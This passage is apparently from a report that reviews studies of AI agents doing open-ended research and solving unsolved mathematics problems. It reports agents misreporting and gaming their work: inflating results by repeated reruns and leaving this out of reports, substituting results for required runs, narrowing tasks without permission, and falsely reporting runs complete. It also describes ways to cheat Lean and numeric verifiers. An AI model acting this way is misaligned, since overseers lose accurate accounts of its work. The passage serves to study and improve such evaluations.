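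Lee and colleagues describe all 114 papers as not honest, but some of the faults look more like carelessness. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run was complete, and this program took its list of runs from the launch script. It reported 41 out of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Carelessness and dishonesty would both mislead a reader, but they need different fixes. An independent check against the original plan would have caught this error, whereas an agent that invents results might also invent the check.

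Other cases are harder to classify. In a problem about quantum circuits, an agent had to run its method on two layouts of qubits. It skipped the most computationally demanding runs on one layout and substituted results it already had, arguing that they had to be the same. It later declared that no data was missing. The agent had recorded the substitution in its log, and its argument may be correct, but the task required the runs.

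Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out why the papers fell short. In 58 runs, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but documented it instead of fixing it, and in 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

### How well the judge matches the scientists

To check the grading, Lee and colleagues gave the author of each original paper three anonymous follow-ups, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They then split the authors' comments into separate criticisms and compared these with the judge model's verdicts:

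| Subject of the criticism | Number | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The perfect agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison starts from criticisms. A judge that failed every paper on every item would have agreed with all of them. The check can't show whether the judge fails papers that a scientist would accept, which matters more when the result is zero valid papers. The check also left out GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the two agents with the highest scores.

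The judge can miss weaknesses that a scientist notices. On the metals problem, the scientist complained that the follow-up summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge rated the same discussion as substantive because the paper compared its method with several others.

GPT-6 Astra also graded its own papers, which ranked highest, and its grades may be biased toward its own way of documenting work. Lee and colleagues tried Opus 5.5 as an alternative judge on 52 papers and chose Astra because it was more consistent. Astra gave the same overall grade in all four gradings for 87% of the papers, compared with 58% for Opus. Opus's four gradings disagreed on whether one of the 52 papers met all the conditions, so at least one grading passed it. With a different judge, the headline result might not have been exactly zero.

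### Is the standard too high?

An agent can do well on most items and still never produce a valid paper. If a direction rubric had 20 independent items, an agent with GPT-6 Astra's average pass rate of 83.6% would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time. But a 90% threshold wouldn't change much, since only 12 of the 135 papers reached it on scientific success, even ignoring missing files and integrity failures.

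Grading errors also add up over a long rubric. About 10% of Astra's ratings on the direction rubrics varied across its four gradings. If this came from random errors, each rating would be wrong about 2.7% of the time, and requiring three passes out of four would reduce that to about 0.4%. On a rubric with 50 items, a flawless paper would then fail about 19% of the time. This is a flaw in the scoring, but it is far too small to explain 135 failures.

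A more serious problem is that the headline result excludes partial success, because an item passes only if it gets the highest rating. In one chemistry problem, the target is to cut the number of certain demanding calculations fivefold. The scientist edited the task so that a twofold or threefold cut would earn partial credit, but a threefold cut adds no more to the count of valid papers than no cut at all.

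The study has no human comparison, so it's unclear how often the scientists would meet their own conditions. They could hardly write a full follow-up in 14 hours, but the agents had no time limit and stopped on their own, so lack of time doesn't explain their failures. A scientist might also have run out of the fixed computing budget. With months to work, an expert would probably meet most of the achievable scientific conditions but might still fail the record-keeping ones, since researchers often don't keep a timestamped plan or a log of every run. Grading the 15 original papers and their code against similar integrity items would be a fairly easy check. If many of them failed too, the figure of 114 would be weaker evidence about AI in particular.

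Some conditions may be impossible to meet, which matters most when the goal is a better method, as in the metals problem. In an exploratory problem, the agent can succeed by showing that a theory breaks down, so an unwelcome result doesn't necessarily mean the paper has failed.

### How open the problems are

All 15 problems are open as far as the scientists know, but the scientists have already made several of the hardest decisions. In the metals problem, they chose the question, the data, the method to beat and the definition of success. The agent could also measure its errors as it worked, much as agents do on REE, where they usually beat the expert solution. The lack of a score therefore can't fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failure. EarthLink's attempt to forecast the Atlantic Niño was open in the same limited way, since its team had chosen the question and the target.

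Giving the agent a research direction makes the results easier to interpret. When an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea or poor execution. Here an expert supplied the idea, so the failures mostly reflect poor execution. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can find a question worth asking.

### InnovationEval: finding a new training method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a test called InnovationEval that does require a new idea. It measures whether an agent can find a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that its model has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Without internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had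 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one.

On a generous reading, Sol matched 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing technique, but its technique also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the permitted part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

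Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Their records show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report did not mention its own reruns.

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had come out that were probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Fable 5 received the paper's full text. None of them matched the original result. Contamination normally makes a test too easy, but here it provided evidence that the agents had trouble implementing the idea as well as finding it.

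The test is very demanding because its standard is a published success. SDPO is one idea that worked, and the comparison leaves out the ideas that other researchers tried without success. A human team with the same 3,000 hours might also have achieved little or nothing. A single technique is also a small sample, so repeating the test with several papers and giving human researchers the same budget would be more informative. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test.

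### Two unpublished papers about AI

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues left more to the agent because they had no fixed measure of success. Agents worked on the same questions as two unpublished papers, whose authors rejected the agents' attempts. One question was about how language models take on different personas and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

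In the detector project, the agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example", because six failures don't show that every approach would fail. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

Another copy of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This suggests that models can recognise weak research more easily than they can improve it, but the evidence is limited. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The check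 on Into the Unknown's judge model has much the same weakness.

Some results were positive. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' early ideas resembled their own. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agent would get stuck in a loop of technical errors, but it didn't.

The design of the test may have contributed to the failures. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. A software fault also forced the harness to reset the session 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. But the two papers had similar problems despite the difference in resets. When the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which didn't have this fault, the agent again ran experiments that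 were too small and found nothing new. Unlike the original agents, it spent all its model credits, in just over two days.

Two of the study's leaders discuss what this could mean for AI progress. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argue that even a hundredfold speed-up of the work that agents do well would have only a small overall effect if many bottlenecks remain. This is Amdahl's law. If agents speed up a share *f* of the work a hundredfold and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

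$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/100}$$

Research becomes about twice as fast if *f* is 50% and about 17 times as fast if it's 95%. The argument therefore depends on how much of AI research is open-ended, and two papers aren't enough to establish that. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they have a known position in the debate about runaway AI progress, which could have influenced the study.

### Why the studies disagree about honesty

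Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking (raising a score without doing the work properly) in agents running Opus 4.8. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But the same model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers for Into the Unknown, and Owen and Bye found that two other models inflated their results.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for experiments or data that the agent had hidden or misrepresented to make its conclusion more convincing. Lee and colleagues' rubrics also cover mismatches between the paper and its code, which can be honest mistakes.

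The harness may also have helped. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent had instructions to double-check its helper agents' work, and it caught five made-up or misreported results from them before any reached the final paper. The incentives also differed, since an agent in InnovationEval could raise its score by repeating a run until it got lucky, while an agent in a shadow evaluation had no such score. Grading the two shadow papers with an integrity rubric like Lee and colleagues' would show how much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions.

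## Unsolved problems in mathematics, where answers can be checked

The papers in Into the Unknown needed a judge model because no program can check whether a research paper succeeds. Many unsolved problems in mathematics are easier to grade, because a computer can often check an agent's counterexample, constructed object or formal proof. Test makers have built several collections of such problems, and in October 2026 OpenAI published one model's results on about 4,000 of them.

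### Checking an answer nobody has seen before

A counterexample is the simplest case. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966, two mathematicians used a computer to find a sum of only four:

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so Euler's conjecture is false. The search was long, but anyone with a calculator can check the result. Searching could not have proved the conjecture if it had been true.

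Other problems ask for an object with certain properties. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Here is one of size 4:

$$\begin{pmatrix} + & + & + & + \\ + & - & + & - \\ + & + & - & - \\ + & - & - & + \end{pmatrix}$$

Rows 2 and 3, for example, match in the first and last positions and differ in the other two. At size 668, a program can quickly check a grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Finding one is harder. At the start of 2026, 668 was the smallest size for which mathematicians expected a grid to exist but had never found one.

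Most conjectures need a proof. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check one, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says he uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Suppose the claim is that the square of an odd number is odd. In Lean, this becomes: if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*, then *n*² = 2*m* + 1 for some whole number *m*. The proof has to supply *m*, and 2*k*² + 2*k* works:

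$$(2k+1)^2 = 4k^2 + 4k + 1 = 2(2k^2 + 2k) + 1$$

If the proof gave *m* = 2*k*² + *k* instead, Lean would reject it because the two sides no longer match. A long proof is a series of small steps like this one, and Lean must accept every step.

### What a Lean check can miss

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone defined "odd" so loosely that it included every number, Lean would still accept the theorem above, but the theorem would be worthless.

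Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* has 68 unsolved conjectures from a collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or liked. An agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean. The paper lists several ways an agent could cheat, such as redefining a term in the conjecture or adding the desired result as an axiom. To prevent this, a separate program compares the agent's statement with a trusted copy, rejects extra axioms and runs the whole proof through Lean's core again. A bug in the core could still let a false proof through, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean blog post, mentions that the core has had such a bug.

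Formal proofs can settle many problems that checking a single object can't. One of the Erdős problems is about sets of *n* whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. No single set can disprove this, because a smaller fraction might still work. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

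Astra did this in the main test, which allowed one attempt and $300 per conjecture, but the result didn't count towards its score because it cost $405. Within the limit, Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures and four other models resolved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since an agent can find a correct argument but run out of money before translating it all into Lean.

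### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI wanted to separate mathematical ability from skill with Lean. Each problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems therefore asks for an object or algorithm and comes with its own checking program, called a verifier. The collection grew to 50 problems in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts them into four tiers:

| Tier | What it means |
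|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two teams have worked on it |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were at this level |
| Major advance | The typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | A candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics |

The tiers rank importance, which is not the same as difficulty. An important problem may turn out to have a short solution.

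Epoch AI retires solved problems and doesn't give models a percentage score. In August 2026, it provisionally marked the problem of finding a Hadamard matrix of size 668 as solved by AI, after a team of three people and Claude found one. By mid-September, it had also labelled several problems as solved jointly by humans and AI. The collection includes a problem that amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, while OpenAI's papers describe infinitely many.

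The verifiers may not recognise every correct answer. Epoch AI tests them on similar problems with known solutions, but in July it removed two problems because of this risk. A verifier can also confirm only that an object works, not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so even a perfect agent might solve only 60% of them.

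This requirement also affects which mathematics the collection can include. Dan Romik, a mathematician who helped choose the problems, points out in Epoch AI's commentary that disproving the Riemann hypothesis would qualify but proving it would not.

### HorizonMath: records and exact formulas

Of the 113 problems in HorizonMath, 103 are unsolved, and the other ten, already solved, are included for calibration (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*).

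Some of the problems require a new record. In one, the agent must write seven rows of six whole numbers. Each row starts at 0 and increases, and every difference between two numbers in the same row must be unique across all seven rows. For example, the shorter row 0, 1, 4, 6 gives each difference from 1 to 6 exactly once. Seven rows of six numbers give 105 differences, so the largest number must be at least 105. The best published answer has a largest number of 112, and any valid answer with 111 or less passes.

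Most of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only calculate approximately. One such number, from a calculation in physics, is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found

$$I_0 = \frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The two terms are about 0.92704 and 0.84721. A match to five decimal places would be weak evidence, since a model that tried 100,000 formulas could easily hit one by luck. The grading program therefore requires up to 20 matching digits, and this formula matches to 140.

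A model can get around this check by calculating the number to 20 digits and submitting those digits, so a judge model rejects answers that use forbidden shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had 10 answers accepted and another 50 that matched numerically but broke the rules, so it would have scored 60 out of 113 on the numerical check alone. The judge model can also make mistakes, and a 20-digit match does not prove that an answer is correct.

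GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum reasoning setting, had the best result, solving 13 of the 113 problems. It solved seven of the ten calibration problems and six of the 103 unsolved ones, and experts verified all six new solutions. The older GPT-5.4 Pro had found three of the same six. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open models solved none of the unsolved problems.

Wang and colleagues also used their judgement to sort the unsolved problems into three difficulty levels, from those probably solvable with known techniques to those whose solution would be a major breakthrough. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three problems, all at the lowest level, and Sol solved three more at the middle level. These results fit the expected order of difficulty, but six solutions are too few to confirm it.

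### OpenProblemBench: four judges and no answer key

OpenProblemBench, released in October 2026, accepts written arguments and doesn't require Lean. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenProblemBench*, collected 46 problems from mathematics and 36 from theoretical physics. Each agent had up to 12 hours per problem. Four judge models then reviewed every argument separately, without a reference answer. The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved:

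| Agent's model | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

All four judges put Astra first, but they disagree about almost everything else. GLM-5.3 solved either one problem or six, depending on the judge. As a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most generous to OpenAI's two models and the harshest on the other three. It may give higher marks to arguments written in a familiar style, or it may be better than the other judges at finding gaps in weak arguments. No experts have checked a sample of the verdicts, so we can't tell which.

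All four judges accepted eight of Astra's solutions, which are the most promising ones. One is about networks in which every connection is an arrow and every point has as many arrows going in as out. The chemist Linus Pauling had a simple estimate of the number of possible arrangements. If each point has *d* connections, it contributes a factor of about

$$\binom{d}{d/2} \Big/ 2^{d/2}$$

With four connections, this gives 6/4 = 1.5, while the exact factor for a very large square grid is about 1.54. The problem was whether the estimate becomes exact as *d* grows, for networks of any size. Qwen3.8-Max proved this only for networks that are not too large compared with *d*. Astra's argument bounds the error by a quantity that depends only on *d*, so it covers every size.

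Agreement between judges is less reassuring if they tend to make the same mistakes. Similarly, one of the agents, Kimi K3, tested its formula for a counting problem against a brute-force count, and the two agreed because both relied on the same incorrect definition.

According to the judge Qwen3.8-Max, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems but only one of the 46 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think this gap is mostly due to the choice of problems. The mathematics list includes famous conjectures such as Goldbach's, which dates from 1742, while many of the physics problems ask for an extension of a recent result.

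### OpenAI's October release

Companies usually announce the problems their models solve and leave out the rest, which Adamczewski and Bloom call a numerator without a denominator. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 was an exception. Its 722 manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9%.

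Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Some of the 372 problems are only partly solved. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The rate of full solutions is therefore about 6%. They also note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Both rates depend heavily on which problems are on the list, so neither is a general measure of how much open mathematics AI can solve.

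OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and by October 10 it had repaired 14 others. None of the three came with Lean code, which would have caught the error if it had covered the affected step. About 45% of the papers did come with Lean code, but theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes Xena's finding that for about 38 of 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "Lean code included" might easily assume that a computer had checked the whole paper.

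The release also says little about guidance, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with internal Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

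This problem was far harder than a typical one in the October release, but the AI worked less autonomously. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore doesn't show whether Claude would have found the approach alone. Anthropic could test this by running the same model several times with only the problem statement, and several more times with Alpöge's initial ideas.

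Even the people involved often can't separate their own contribution from the AI's. In August, Epoch AI marked a problem about M23, a particular group of symmetries, as solved by humans, although one of the solvers had said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. A month later, Epoch AI introduced its "human + AI" label for cases in which people directed the work but probably wouldn't have succeeded without AI.

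### From mathematics to experimental science

The Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering's *Scientific Challenge Atlas*, developed with OpenAI and two US national laboratories, collects open problems from across science. It divides them by what is holding them back:

| Limited by | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Someone to work out what existing theory and data already imply |
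| Computing | A clever search through many possibilities, using a simulation that scientists trust |
| Measurement | New data, because the existing data can't settle the question or the models aren't reliable enough |

The atlas accepts only problems where progress is limited by reasoning or computing, and each entry must specify what an answer would look like and how to check it. Open problems in mathematics fit these conditions well, so success on them is most likely to carry over to theoretical physics and other fields where a derivation or calculation can settle the question.

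For problems limited by computing, an answer is only as reliable as the simulation used to check it. Suppose an agent searches 10,000 possible battery materials, of which ten would work, and the simulation is wrong 1% of the time. The simulation will pass about ten good materials and 100 bad ones. A laboratory then has to test all 110, so the project is now limited by measurement. Searching more candidates will turn up more of the simulation's mistakes. Lean has no comparable error rate, so a mathematician can let an agent try millions of ideas and keep the one that passes.

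Some problems are limited by the available data, even though they seem limited by reasoning. EarthLink, for example, had only 29 summers on which to test its Atlantic Niño forecasts, and more reasoning cannot add to that number.

### Why nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is

Before anyone solves a problem, its difficulty is a guess based on its age, its fame and who has tried it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom made additional attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using different budgets and settings. Counting the main test as well, Astra resolved five conjectures:

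| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Bloom had picked all 68 conjectures as among the hardest and most interesting that remained. Problem 74 was nevertheless easy for Astra, which solved it every time. Astra could also solve Problem 1, the question about subset sums, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems.

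The other 63 conjectures can't yet be ranked by difficulty. Astra completed two to five attempts on 56 of them without success. Three failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 71%, so some of these problems may be no harder than 548 or 571, while others may be far beyond any current model.

Even experts find it hard to predict which problems AI will solve. In his commentary on Epoch AI's collection, Romik expected that for at least the next year, AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. But only 78 of the 372 results in the October release were counterexamples, and the Riemann hypothesis was solved with a general proof the following month.

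Solving a problem can also change how people see it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture that two mathematicians published in 2019 and tried several times to prove. After AI solved it, Epoch AI decided that it had never been notable enough for the collection and removed it. The decision may have been right, but if problems get this scrutiny mainly after AI solves them, the collection will lose the easier problems that AI has solved and make AI look weaker than it is.

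Test designers can calibrate difficulty by using problems that someone has solved but not published. The First Proof project takes such problems from its contributors' own research, so each contributor knows how hard the solution was to find. In the project's second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The grading took thirty expert referees and would have to be repeated for each new system.
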